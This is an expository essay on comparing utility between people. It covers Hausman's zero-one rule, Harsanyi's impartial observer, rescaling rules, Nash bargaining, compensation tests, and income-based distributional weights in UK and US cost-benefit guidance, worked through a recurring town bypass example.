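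Levy and Peart add that the people economists study have to compare different people's utilities, whether or not economists do. Edgeworth's equations for exchange allowed for this. A sympathetic trader maximises $P + \lambda\Pi$, where $P$ is the trader's own utility, $\Pi$ is the other trader's, and $\lambda$ is what Edgeworth called a coefficient of effective sympathy. Nobody could choose a value for $\lambda$ without some idea of how the two utilities compare.

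### Can preference satisfaction be compared?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks Robbins reached a largely correct conclusion for the wrong reasons. His article *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) is about the view that people's well-being consists in the satisfaction of their preferences, regardless of how they feel about it. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that Hausman has called accurate, he argues that if utility only represents preference, Carl's utility for an outcome shows only where that outcome stands in Carl's ranking. Saying that Carl is better off than Ana would then have to mean that the world stands higher in his ranking than in hers.

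Hausman argues that this usually makes no sense for ordinal rankings. We can compare two people who are both at the top of their rankings, or both at the bottom, and we can say that someone at the top is better off than someone in between. But we can't compare two people who are both in between. Counting the options below each of them doesn't help, because we can divide options as finely as we like. If Carl distinguishes a bypass with blue signs from a bypass with green signs, he has more options below his quiet garden, but he is not better off. Once rankings include lotteries, there are infinitely many options above and below every intermediate one.

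Cardinal utilities help only if the scale has a top and a bottom. Without them, each person is infinitely far from both ends. With them, Hausman thinks there is exactly one correct method, the zero-one rule, which measures how far up the whole scale a person is:

$$\frac{U_i(x) - U_i(\text{worst})}{U_i(\text{best}) - U_i(\text{worst})}.$$

"Best" and "worst" here cover everything the person has conceived of, not just the options on the town's list. Earlier writers, going back to Isbell in 1959, defended the rule as fair, but Hausman's defence doesn't mention fairness. If Ana and Carl are both at the bottom, none of their preferences is satisfied, so neither person's preferences can be better satisfied than the other's. If we said that Ana's bottom was lower than Carl's, and her preferences then changed to match his with no effect on how well satisfied they were, we would have to say both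 that her well-being had risen and that it had stayed the same.

Hausman accepts that the rule has strange consequences. Suppose Carl's worst conceivable outcome is at 0 on his own scale, his best is at 100, and his present life is at 60, so he scores 0.6. If he then reads a travel magazine and imagines an outcome at 150, his score falls to 0.4, though nothing else in his life has changed. The rule therefore rates people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss and better off if they are good at imagining misery.

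Hausman uses the zero-one rule to argue that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that if it were, the rule would be the only way to compare people's well-being. He objects that the rule gives morally unacceptable comparisons, and that an account of well-being has to permit acceptable ones. Weintraub (1996), in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule being the only way fail, and that the requirement to permit acceptable comparisons, if correct, would undermine other plausible accounts of well-being too.

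The argument is strongest against people who hold that utility is only preference. They can't reply that Carl's worst outcome hurts less than Ana's, because their theory doesn't include felt experience. Anyone who thinks felt experience matters in its own right can give this reply, but must then answer Robbins's question of how to compare experiences.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi tried to make comparisons a matter of preference after all, by giving someone preferences about being different people. He asked us to imagine an observer who has to choose a policy without knowing who they will be. The observer has an equal chance of becoming each person, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If $V(i,x)$ is the observer's utility for being person $i$ under option $x$, an observer who satisfies the expected-utility axioms ranks options by

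$$\frac{V(1,x) + V(2,x) + \dots + V(n,x)}{n}.$$

This is an equally weighted average of utilities. For a fixed number of people, it ranks options the same way the sum does.

Preferences between being Ana on a quiet street and being Carl with a quiet garden are called extended preferences. They contain all of the comparison between people. Two observers might assign the following numbers in the bypass case.

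| | First observer, bypass | First observer, no road | Second observer, bypass | Second observer, no road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Being Ben | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Being Carl | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 6.67 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |

The first observer would build the bypass and the second would not, though both are equally impartial. They disagree only about how bad it would be to be Carl, living beside a busy road.

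Harsanyi expected such disagreements to disappear with better information. He thought the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so anyone with Carl's upbringing, biology and experience would want what Carl wants. Observers who knew these laws would then assign the same numbers. John Broome argued in *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference* (1993) that observers could know these laws and still disagree. A monk and a merchant might both understand how each came to want what he wants, but each could still prefer his own way of life, with his own tastes.

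Hausman asks whose preferences the extended preferences are supposed to be. Whether Carl is better off than Ana can't depend on what some bystander happens to prefer. A bystander might also prefer to be Ana because she is noble, even if she is miserable. And if the bystander prefers Carl's position because they think he is better off, the preference can't be what makes that belief true. Hausman also thinks Harsanyi's psychological laws wouldn't help. We know something about what causes people's preferences, but we would need laws that connect those preferences to a common measure of satisfaction, and we have no evidence for any.

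The observer's numbers also mix benefit with caution, a complaint Sen made about the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, suggests adding up the utilities of imaginary delegates instead. Each delegate wants the same things as the person they represent but is neutral about risk. This separates welfare from caution in theory, but to work out the utilities of Ana's delegate, the town would first need to know how much of her score for the night-time ban comes from caution.

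The thought experiment is still useful because a councillor who imagines being Carl has to consider his bad sleep as well as his bank balance. But if two careful councillors end up with the numbers in the table, impartiality alone gives neither of them a reason to change theirs.

### Comparisons as ethical judgements

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1991), Peter Hammond accepted that comparisons are ethical judgements and argued that they should express what an ethical decision-maker would choose when people's interests conflict. Saying that Carl's loss is larger than Ben's gain then means, roughly, that it would be wrong to impose the loss on Carl for the sake of Ben's gain.

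Hammond's approach seems circular, because the town wanted to compare utilities in order to decide whether to build the road, and the approach seems to need that decision first. It can avoid this by starting from a different case. Suppose the council agrees that it would be right to move a bus stop if Carl lost 100 units and Ben gained 50. Each of Carl's units then counts for at most half of one of Ben's. If Ana's and Ben's units count equally, Carl's loss of 6,000 in the bypass case is worth at most 3,000 of their units. Their combined gain is 4,000, so the council is committed to building the bypass.

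That works only if the council's judgements are consistent, and Hausman objects that value judgements often aren't. The council might be sure about the bus stop and equally sure that the bypass would be unfair to Carl. It would then have to revise one of these judgements or decide that something other than utility matters. Either way, it would know what the disagreement was about, which it could not learn from a total in unexamined units.

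### Ranking some options and leaving others unranked

The arguments so far mostly assume that we either need a precise exchange rate between people or can have none. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) takes a position in between, which he traces to work by Sen from around 1970. He proposes using the easy comparisons and doing without the hard ones. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, it is hard to dispute that Zara is better off. If both families live in similar comfort, we may be unable to say who is happier.

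One version uses a set of possible weights. Let $W$ contain every list of weights $(w_1, \dots, w_n)$ that we can't rule out. Option $x$ is at least as good as option $y$ only if

$$w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x) \ge w_1U_1(y) + \dots + w_nU_n(y)$$

for every list in $W$. If some lists favour $x$ and others favour $y$, the two options stay unranked.

Suppose the town is so unsure about Carl that one of his units might be worth anything from a tenth of one of Ana's to ten of them. A noise barrier that gains Ana 3,000 units and loses Carl 100 is clearly an improvement, because his loss is worth at most 1,000 of her units, though a rule that required everyone's consent could not recommend it. But Carl's loss of 6,000 from the bypass could be worth anything from 600 to 60,000 of Ana's units, against a gain of 4,000 for Ana and Ben, so the bypass and the status quo are unranked. The town should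 build the bypass if it could narrow the range for Carl's unit to between a tenth and a half of Ana's, but not if the narrower range were 0.8 to 2.

Pivato thinks that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the very rich to the very poor, spend money on disaster relief, or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. He also proves that if a ranking of risky options respects people's unanimous preferences, ignores who is who, and satisfies a version of the independence axiom of expected utility, it must agree with the approximate utilitarian ranking on every pair of options the latter covers.

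He offers two explanations for the gaps. There may be a true and complete comparison that we don't know, or no such comparison may exist. If the first is right, the town could pay for a study of how people sleep beside busy roads and hope to close some of the gaps. If the second is right, no study could close all of them.

Pivato finds further evidence for interpersonal comparisons in how people think about their own lives. Someone can judge that she was happier at university than at school, or choose therapy that will change what she wants. She is comparing herself at different times, with different psychologies. This makes it harder to hold that a difference in psychology rules out comparison. It is weaker evidence that Ana and Carl can be compared, because nobody remembers being both of them.

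A town that has to decide needs some way to settle the unranked cases. It can put them to a vote or adopt a formula that always produces an exchange rate between people's utilities.

### Three ways to rescale

Each rule below replaces each person's utilities with new numbers, then adds those numbers across people. Let $m_i$ and $M_i$ be the lowest and highest utility that person $i$ gets from any option on the list.

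**Equal range** gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1:

$$\frac{U_i(x) - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

Adding the results gives the rule that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens called *Relative Utilitarianism* in their 1999 paper of that name. They showed that, for preferences over lotteries, it is the only rule that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Using it means judging that going from their worst option to their best matters equally for everyone. Hausman's zero-one rule is similar, but he would apply the formula to everything a person has conceived of, not just the options in one decision.

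**Equal variance** makes everyone's utilities equally spread out around their average:

$$\frac{U_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the person's average utility over the options, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from $\mu_i$. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended this rule in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They devised it mainly to give moral theories equal influence when someone is unsure which of them is right and has no common unit for how much is at stake under each. Applied to people, the rule treats a typical difference between options as equally important for everyone. It takes every option into account, whereas equal range sets a person's scale using only the two extremes.

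**Equal total** gives everyone the same number of points to spread over the options:

$$\frac{U_i(x) - m_i}{\sum_y \big(U_i(y) - m_i\big)}.$$

The sum runs over all the options $y$, so each person's scores add up to 1. This reflects a judgement that everyone should have the same total support to give. Someone who likes only one option gives it the whole point, while someone who likes ten equally gives each a tenth of a point.

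All three rules make Jevons's puzzle irrelevant. If Carl feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ana, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The rules therefore treat the two equally without establishing whether they feel things equally strongly.

### How an extra option can change the choice

Suppose the town is now comparing three routes, with these utilities on each person's own scale.

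| | Route X | Route Y | Route Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Carl | 4 | 0 | −40 |

At first only X and Y are on the list. Under equal range, Ana and Carl each score X at 1 and Y at 0, and Ben does the reverse, so X wins 2 to 1.

Then an engineer adds Z, which would run past Carl's bedroom. Nobody prefers it to either of the other routes. Ana's scores become 1 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z. Ben's are 0, 1 and 0. Carl's lowest utility is now −40, so his range is 44 and his scores are 1, 40/44 (about 0.91) and 0. The totals are 2 for X, about 2.41 for Y and 0 for Z, so the town switches from X to Y. It would also switch under the other two rules.

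| Rule | X and Y only | With Z added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | X 2, Y 1 | X 2, Y 2.41, Z 0 |
| Equal variance | X 1, Y −1 | X 1.32, Y 2.02, Z −3.34 |
| Equal total | X 2, Y 1 | X 1.19, Y 1.81, Z 0 |

Under equal range, adding Z shrinks the difference between X and Y from 1 to 0.5 for Ana and from 1 to 0.09 for Carl, but leaves it at 1 for Ben. If the original units were comparable, the totals would be 14 for X, 10 for Y and −50 for Z, and adding Z would not affect the choice between X and Y.

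A defender of equal range can say that the town learned something from Z. When there were only two options, the rule treated Carl's 4 units as the most he could care about anything. Adding Z showed that he could lose ten times as much, so his preference for X over Y was mild. If the full range is equally important for everyone, a longer list of options gives a better estimate of how much each person cares.

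This defence is reasonable for some options but not for others. An official who favours Y could add Z just to change the result, knowing that nobody would choose Z. The town could prevent this by fixing the scale in advance, using a standard list of outcomes ranging from, say, severe illness to excellent health. The choice between X and Y would then depend on the standard list instead of on Z, so the town would have to defend that list as a fair basis for comparing people.

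Equal total has a further problem, which resembles vote splitting. If the list again has only X and Y, and the engineer replaces X with three versions that differ only in the colour of the lamp posts, Ana and Carl each give a third of a point to each version. Each version then gets about 0.67. Ben still gives his whole point to Y, which wins with a total of 1. Under equal range, every version of X would get a total of 2. Equal variance would also still favour X in this case, but in general its scales depend on how many near-copies are on the list. To avoid that, its users have to decide how much weight each option gets in the average.

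### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash's approach, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), replaces the common scale with a fallback point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Write $d_i$ for person $i$'s utility at that point. Among the options that leave nobody below their fallback, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\big(U_1(x) - d_1\big)\big(U_2(x) - d_2\big)\cdots\big(U_n(x) - d_n\big).$$

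Nash's solution is the product-of-gains rule from the earlier comparison, and changing anyone's unit of utility does not affect it. Pivato lists it with relative utilitarianism and a rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky as ways to settle a bargain without comparing utilities. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could hope for.

Nash derived his formula from four conditions. No available option may be better for everyone than the solution. The solution must not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale, and it must treat people alike if their positions are alike. It must also stay the same if unchosen options are removed, provided the fallback does not change.

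Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl get route Z if they can't agree. Under route X their gains over Z are 20, 0 and 44, so the product of the gains is 0. Under Y their gains are 10, 10 and 40, and the product is 4,000, so Y wins. Now suppose that Ben would also lose a contract if they failed to agree, which lowers his fallback utility from 0 to −10. His gain is then 10 under X and 20 under Y. The products are 8,800 for X and 8,000 for Y, so X wins. Nobody's utility for either route has changed, but Ben no longer gets his way because he now has more to lose from refusing to agree.

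Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery between options. If they do so here, the best lottery gives X a chance of about 5 per cent when Ben's fallback is 0, and about 61 per cent when it is −10.

The method therefore makes sense as an account of what people might agree to when each can walk away, but whether the result is fair depends on whether the fallback is fair. If Ana has asthma and would suffer badly without a deal, the formula gives her less because she needs the deal. The town could choose a more equal starting point, but it would need to justify that choice, which would probably require comparing how well off people are.

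When lotteries are available, the option that maximises the Nash product also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain at that option. These weights give exchange rates between people's utilities, but they come from the bargain itself, not from evidence about how much people feel.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick illustrated the danger of unlimited stakes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a utility monster, which gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A society that maximises the sum of utilities would have to give the monster everyone's resources, and perhaps sacrifice the people themselves. Robbins's visitor, who claims ten times the satisfaction of an inferior caste, is asking for the same treatment on a smaller scale.

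Hausman argues that if utility is ordinal, the utility monster can't coherently claim larger gains, because an ordinal scale only ranks options. Utilitarians can't use this argument, because adding up utilities requires a scale that also measures the differences between them.

Rescaling stops the monster from winning just because its utilities are huge, but some rescaling rules are stricter than others. Suppose there are 100 options. The monster wants a feast and doesn't care which of the other 99 it gets. Each ordinary person thinks 50 options are equally good and the other 50, including the feast, are equally bad. One option they all like is a picnic.

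| Rule | Monster's gain from feast over picnic | Each person's loss | People needed to outvote the monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal variance | 10.05 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal total | 1 | 0.02 | 51 |

The size of the monster's original gain, whether a hundred or a billion, makes no difference. Under equal range, the monster counts like anyone else. Under equal variance or equal total, it gets extra influence because it cares about only one option, and that influence grows as the list of options gets longer. If the fallback is the life people already have, the Nash solution excludes any option that makes anyone worse off, however much the monster would enjoy it.

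These protections against utility monsters also work against people with serious but ordinary needs. Suppose the town has money for either a minibus to the hospital or hanging flower baskets. Dora needs the minibus to get to dialysis, while Ana and Ben slightly prefer the baskets. With two options, each rescaling rule gives all three the same influence, so the baskets win by two to one. If the fallback is to buy neither, and nobody gains from the option they didn't want, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives Dora a one-in-three chance of getting the minibus, whether she needs it for dialysis or only wants it for shopping.

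A wider scale would help Dora. If the town measured everyone's stakes against the best and worst lives they could have, dialysis might be half of her range and flower baskets a thousandth of Ana's or Ben's. The minibus would then win by 0.5 to 0.002. But this assumes that whole lives have equal ranges, which is doubtful once the sum includes very different beings. In the discussion below the summary of Hausman's article, one participant objected that the zero-one rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as much as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense, but agreed that the rule probably gives humans and other animals the same weight.

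Some people may also have larger stakes than others even on a whole-life scale, for example because a nerve disorder makes all their pain more intense. A rule that gives everyone the same range can't allow for this. The town could let a person's weight rise to, say, ten times the normal one given good medical evidence. That would still stop a monster that claims to be a million times more sensitive, since more than ten people with as much of their own range at stake could outweigh it. But the town would have to justify the limit of ten, and it would be comparing people's feelings again to decide who qualified.

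## Using money as the common unit

Cost-benefit analysis adds up money, so nobody has to ask whether Carl's units of utility are as large as Ana's, and the town can compare the noise in his garden directly with the price of asphalt. But the total doesn't measure utility, because losing 1,000 would matter more to Ana than to Carl. Some economists have defended the money total by arguing that it shows whether the winners could compensate the losers, which seems to involve no comparison between people. Others accept that comparisons are unavoidable, and weight each person's money by their income.

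### The compensation test

Nicholas Kaldor proposed the compensation test in 1939, after Robbins had argued that economists could not, as scientists, compare different people's satisfaction. John Hicks took it up in the same year. A change passes the test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and at least one person would still be better off than before. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Landlords lost and people who bought bread gained, but the government could have taxed the gainers to make up the landlords' losses. Kaldor thought that whether it should do so was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

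The bypass fails this test, because Ana and Ben would pay at most 4,000 between them and Carl wants 6,000. If Carl wanted only 3,500, it would pass, because Ana could pay him 2,700 and Ben 900, which would leave all three better off than without the road. To know this, we only need each person's comparison of their own situation with and without the road and the payment, not a judgment about whether Carl suffers more than Ana benefits.

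Hicks also proposed a reverse test, in which a change passes if the losers couldn't bribe the winners to give it up. The two versions can disagree, because people often ask more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. Suppose Carl would pay only 3,500 to stop the bypass, while Ana and Ben would want 4,500 to give it up. The bypass still fails Kaldor's version, since Carl wants 6,000 to accept it, which is more than Ana and Ben would pay. But it passes Hicks's version, because Carl would not pay the 4,500 they want. In effect, Carl has a right to quiet under Kaldor's version, while Ana and Ben have a right to the bypass under Hicks's.

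### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a more serious problem. Two plans can each pass Kaldor's test against the other. Suppose the town can divide a plot of land into allotments and parking spaces in two ways. Ana and Ben both prefer one of each to two of the same kind, and two of the same kind to only one.

| | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Green plan | two allotments | one parking space |
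| Parking plan | one allotment | two parking spaces |

If the town switches from the green plan to the parking plan, Ben gains and Ana loses. The switch passes the test because Ben could then give Ana one of his parking spaces. She would have one allotment and one space, which she prefers to two allotments, and he would still have one space, as he did before.

Now suppose the town switches back. Ana gains and Ben loses, but Ana could give Ben one of her two allotments. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to two parking spaces, and she would still have one allotment. The switch back passes the test too, so a town that followed the test would keep switching between the two plans indefinitely.

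This can happen because a parking space is worth more to someone who doesn't have one, so the value of each plan depends on who owns what. Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. Under that rule, neither plan for the plot beats the other. But W. M. Gorman found in 1955 that under this stricter rule one plan can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third.

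### Boadway's result

Analysts usually add up people's valuations rather than look for a set of payments that would work. If the total is positive, they assume that the winners could compensate the losers. Robin Boadway proved in 1974 that a positive total doesn't guarantee this when the change affects prices.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only customers at a market that has 100 crates of fruit and 100 crates of bread. If $f$ and $b$ are the amounts of fruit and bread a person gets, Ana's utility is $f^{3/4}b^{1/4}$ and Ben's is $f^{1/4}b^{3/4}$. Ana therefore spends three quarters of her money on fruit, and Ben spends a quarter of his. They each start with 100 units of money. The council then takes 50 from Ben and gives it to Ana, which raises demand for fruit and lowers demand for bread.

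| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of fruit | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Price of bread | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ana's money | 100 | 150 |
| Ana's crates of fruit and bread | 75 and 25 | 90 and 50 |
| Ben's money | 100 | 50 |
| Ben's crates of fruit and bread | 25 and 75 | 10 and 50 |

At the new prices, Ana would need about 110 to be as well off as before, so her gain is worth about 40 to her. Ben would need about 85 and has only 50, so he has lost about 35. The total is about +5, even though the market contains the same goods as before and Ana and Ben had already traded until neither could gain without the other losing. Ana cannot make up Ben's loss and keep the 5, because prices would move again as she paid him. If the council reverses the transfer, the total for that change is also about +5.

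The extra 5 appears because each valuation takes the new prices as fixed. At those prices, Ana and Ben together have just enough money to buy everything they had before. Each could be as satisfied as before for less than their old goods would cost, by buying more of the cheaper bread and less fruit. The valuations count both savings as gains, but Ana and Ben can't both buy more bread because there are only 100 crates.

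A small bypass has little effect on prices, so the town need not worry much about Boadway's result. It matters more for a national housing programme or a tariff, which can change rents, wages and food prices for millions of people.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Even when compensation is possible, it usually isn't paid. If the town pays Carl enough, everyone gains and nobody needs to weigh his losses against other people's gains. If it doesn't pay him, it can hardly defend his loss by saying that somebody could have compensated him. Amartya Sen concluded that compensation tests are either redundant or unconvincing.

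Hicks hoped that if governments applied the test to many decisions, people would win some and lose others, so that most would gain in the long run. This is plausible if wins and losses are spread at random. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose the lorries must go past either Ana's house or Carl's. Ana would pay 3,000 to be rid of them and Carl would pay 6,000, so the lorries go past Ana's. If the town then needs a site for a waste depot, it is likely to put that near Ana too, for the same reason. She may keep losing even if everyone accurately states what they would pay.

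So if the town uses the test to justify leaving Carl or Ana uncompensated, it is still comparing people, because it treats an extra 1,000 as equally important to everyone.

### Deriving a weight from income

Distributional weights replace this assumption with an explicit one about the marginal utility of money, which is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of it. Let $u(y)$ be the utility of having income $y$. Its slope $u'(y)$ is the marginal utility of money. Suppose that whenever income rises by 1 per cent, marginal utility falls by about $\varepsilon$ per cent, whether the person is rich or poor. The number $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of marginal utility, written here as a positive number. In symbols,

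$$-\frac{y\,u''(y)}{u'(y)} = \varepsilon.$$

The only functions with this property have

$$u'(y) = k\,y^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. If person $i$ has income $y_i$ and gains a small amount of money $\Delta_i$, their utility rises by about $u'(y_i)\Delta_i$. Adding this up over everyone gives the change in total utility. To express the result in money again, we divide by the marginal utility of someone on the median income $y_{\text{med}}$. Each person's gain or loss is then multiplied by

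$$w_i = \frac{u'(y_i)}{u'(y_{\text{med}})} = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $k$ cancels out because we assumed it was the same for everyone. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, every weight is 1 and we are again just adding money. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a gain counts in proportion to its share of the person's income, so Ana's 12 per cent counts four times as much as Carl's 3 per cent.

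### The bypass with weights

Suppose the median income is 75,000, which is also Ben's income, and $\varepsilon$ is 1.4.

| Person | Income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25,000 | +3,000 | 4.66 | +13,970 |
| Ben | 75,000 | +1,000 | 1.00 | +1,000 |
| Carl | 200,000 | −6,000 | 0.25 | −1,520 |
| Total | | −2,000 | | about +13,400 |

The town should now build the bypass. The total becomes positive once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.22, which is far below 1.4. At that value, Ana's money counts about 1.3 times as much as Ben's, and Carl's counts about 0.8 times as much as Ben's.

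The formula is exact only for small changes, and 3,000 is a lot for Ana. If she paid that much, each unit of money would be harder to give up than the last. Allowing for this raises the total to about 14,800, so the approximation makes little difference here.

The assumption about $k$ matters more. It implies that two people with the same income get the same utility from an extra unit of money, so the weights depend only on income. If Carl felt everything ten times as strongly as the others, his weight should be ten times as large, and the total would be slightly negative again. Anyone who rejects comparisons between people will therefore reject the weights too. But if the town is willing to assume that people are roughly alike in how much they can gain from money, it has a good reason to build the road, and an unweighted total would have hidden that reason.

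### Estimating how fast the value of money falls

In 2025, the UK Treasury commissioned an independent review of how the government compares costs and benefits at different dates. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) sets out four kinds of evidence on $\varepsilon$, from very different kinds of behaviour.

Income tax is one source. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. We can then work out $\varepsilon$ from a person's marginal tax rate, the rate on the last pound earned, and average tax rate, the share of total income paid in tax:

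$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1-\text{marginal rate})}{\ln(1-\text{average rate})}.$$

If someone pays 30 per cent tax on the last pound and 20 per cent overall, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.6. A flat tax, with the same rate on every pound, gives exactly 1. Researchers can also estimate $\varepsilon$ from how much people shift their spending between years when interest rates change, how much insurance they buy, and how their reported life satisfaction varies with income.

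| Evidence from the UK | Estimate of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Recent tax schedule | 1.52 |
| Tax schedules from 1949 to 2010 | about 1.57 |
| Spending over time and interest rates | 1.58 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.19 |
| Reported life satisfaction | 1.32 |

Most of these figures come from an earlier study by Groom and David Maddison, who pooled their estimates to get about 1.5. Daniel Acland and David Greenberg's meta-analysis gave 1.6. Estimates from other contexts vary more. Freeman and Groom report that those based on foreign aid can be below 1, while some experiments on risk and inequality give values well above 2.

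The UK estimates agree more closely than one might expect, but each depends on a strong assumption. Governments don't set taxes only to equalise sacrifices, since they also need revenue and worry about tax avoidance and people working less. People may buy insurance because they dislike uncertainty or misjudge risks, so Sen's objection that choices under risk reflect caution as well as benefit applies here too. Life satisfaction is closer to what a utilitarian wants to measure, but researchers must assume that a score of 7 means roughly the same to different people.

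Freeman and Groom suggest testing a candidate value of $\varepsilon$ by imagining a transfer that loses money on the way. If one person consumes twice as much as another, a small transfer from the richer to the poorer does more good than harm until the share lost reaches 50 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 1, 58 per cent if it is 1.25, 65 per cent if it is 1.5 and 75 per cent if it is 2. Someone who finds a loss of 65 per cent unacceptable should choose a value lower than 1.5.

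They settled on 1.25, a compromise between kinds of evidence that measure somewhat different things. They gave less weight to private choices about saving and risk than to taxes, life satisfaction and expert judgement. In a survey of economists, the average recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1. The median in the review's own survey was also 1, but it was 1.4 among the experts who responded.

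The choice between these values doesn't matter for the original bypass, because they are all far above 0.22. It would matter if Carl lost 40,000 instead of 6,000, because the weighted total would then be −5,000 with $\varepsilon = 1$ but about +1,100 with $\varepsilon = 1.25$.

### Official weights in the United States and Britain

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation from within the president's office, issues Circular A-4, a guide for agencies on how to analyse proposed rules. The 2023 revision allowed agencies to use the weighting formula above, with $\varepsilon$ set at 1.4. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), OMB published a draft in April 2023 and the final version in November, and the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025. Circular A-94, a companion document on federal spending, contained the same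 weights and was still in force when she wrote.

Robinson doubts that new wording would have changed much by itself. Agencies had often ignored the previous circular's requirements, and many of their analyses did not cover who gained and who lost. To apply a weight, an agency needs to know the incomes of the people its rule affects, and collecting that information takes time, money and trained staff.

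*The Green Book 2026* (February 2026) uses a similar formula with an exponent of 1.3. The formula compares the median income of the group affected by a proposal with the national median, after adjusting for household size and make-up. Analysts must present the weighted estimate beside the unweighted one. If we treat the three incomes as already adjusted, the bypass report would show both −2,000 and about +11,800, and the decision-maker would see how much the weights changed the result.

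Using one median income to weight a whole group can be misleading. Suppose two people on Ana's street have incomes of 10,000 and 40,000, and each gains 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.4, the weight at their median income, 25,000, is 4.66. Their individual weights are about 16.8 and 2.4, which average 9.6. In a simulation of UK incomes by Freeman and Groom, the Green Book method gives the poorest fifth of people about 7.4 times the weight of the richest fifth. Averaging individual weights raises that ratio to about 9.1. The Green Book figure would still be reasonable if the benefits went mainly to people in the middle of each group.

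The Treasury also uses an elasticity to compare present and future people. If people become richer, an extra pound will matter less to them, which is one reason to discount future benefits. Yet HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in the same month as the Green Book, sets this elasticity at 1.0, not 1.3. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes. They recognise that inequality between generations differs from inequality between contemporaries, but defend the shared figure as a convenient convention. After the review, the government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026).

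### Viscusi's objections

The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft of Circular A-4 for OMB, opposed its weights. He calculated how they would affect households at different incomes, with a median of \$75,000. To illustrate the effect on property, he assumed each household owned a house worth one year's income.

| Household income and market value of house | Weight | Weighted value of house |
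|---|---|---|
| \$25,000 | 4.66 | \$116,400 |
| \$50,000 | 1.76 | \$88,200 |
| \$75,000 | 1.00 | \$75,000 |
| \$100,000 | 0.67 | \$66,800 |
| \$200,000 | 0.25 | \$50,600 |
| \$400,000 | 0.10 | \$38,400 |
| \$1,000,000 | 0.03 | \$27,000 |

Viscusi finds it somewhat paradoxical that the weighted value falls as the market value rises. This follows from choosing an elasticity, $\varepsilon$, above 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, losing a house worth a year's income would count the same for every household. At 1.4, the same proportional loss counts for less the higher the household's income. Someone who thinks losing everything is equally bad for rich and poor therefore has a reason to prefer an elasticity of 1.

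His main complaint is that following the weights would be wasteful. An agency might spend up to \$116,400 of a median household's money to save a house worth \$25,000. If it instead let the house be lost and paid the owner \$70,700, the owner and the agency would each be \$45,700 better off.

He also gives a case in which the weights hurt poorer households. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying every house on a block. After weighting, protecting a \$50,000 house is worth \$882 and protecting a \$400,000 house is worth \$384, so the average on a block with one of each is \$633. If protection costs \$700 per house, the agency would protect a block of two \$50,000 houses but not the mixed block, so the poorer household loses protection because it has a rich neighbour. Without weights, protecting the two houses on the mixed block would be worth \$500 and \$4,000, well above the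 total cost, and the agency would protect them. The agency could avoid this problem by protecting houses individually where possible, but a flood wall usually protects everyone behind it.

Viscusi also objects that nobody can reproduce the figure of 1.4. OMB said it had considered six lines of evidence but did not explain how it combined them. It left out Acland and Greenberg's estimate of 1.6 because their data included 75 duplicates. Viscusi's criticism of the procedure is fair, though 1.4 is well within the range of the UK estimates.

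Viscusi's broader objection is that the weights don't represent society's values. President Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households earning less than \$400,000, yet his administration's weights implied that a dollar mattered only a tenth as much to a household earning \$400,000 as to one earning the median income. He thinks a government that believed this should have wanted much higher taxes on such households. But a government can believe that a dollar matters less to rich people and still not raise their taxes, because it expects them to respond by working less or avoiding the tax.

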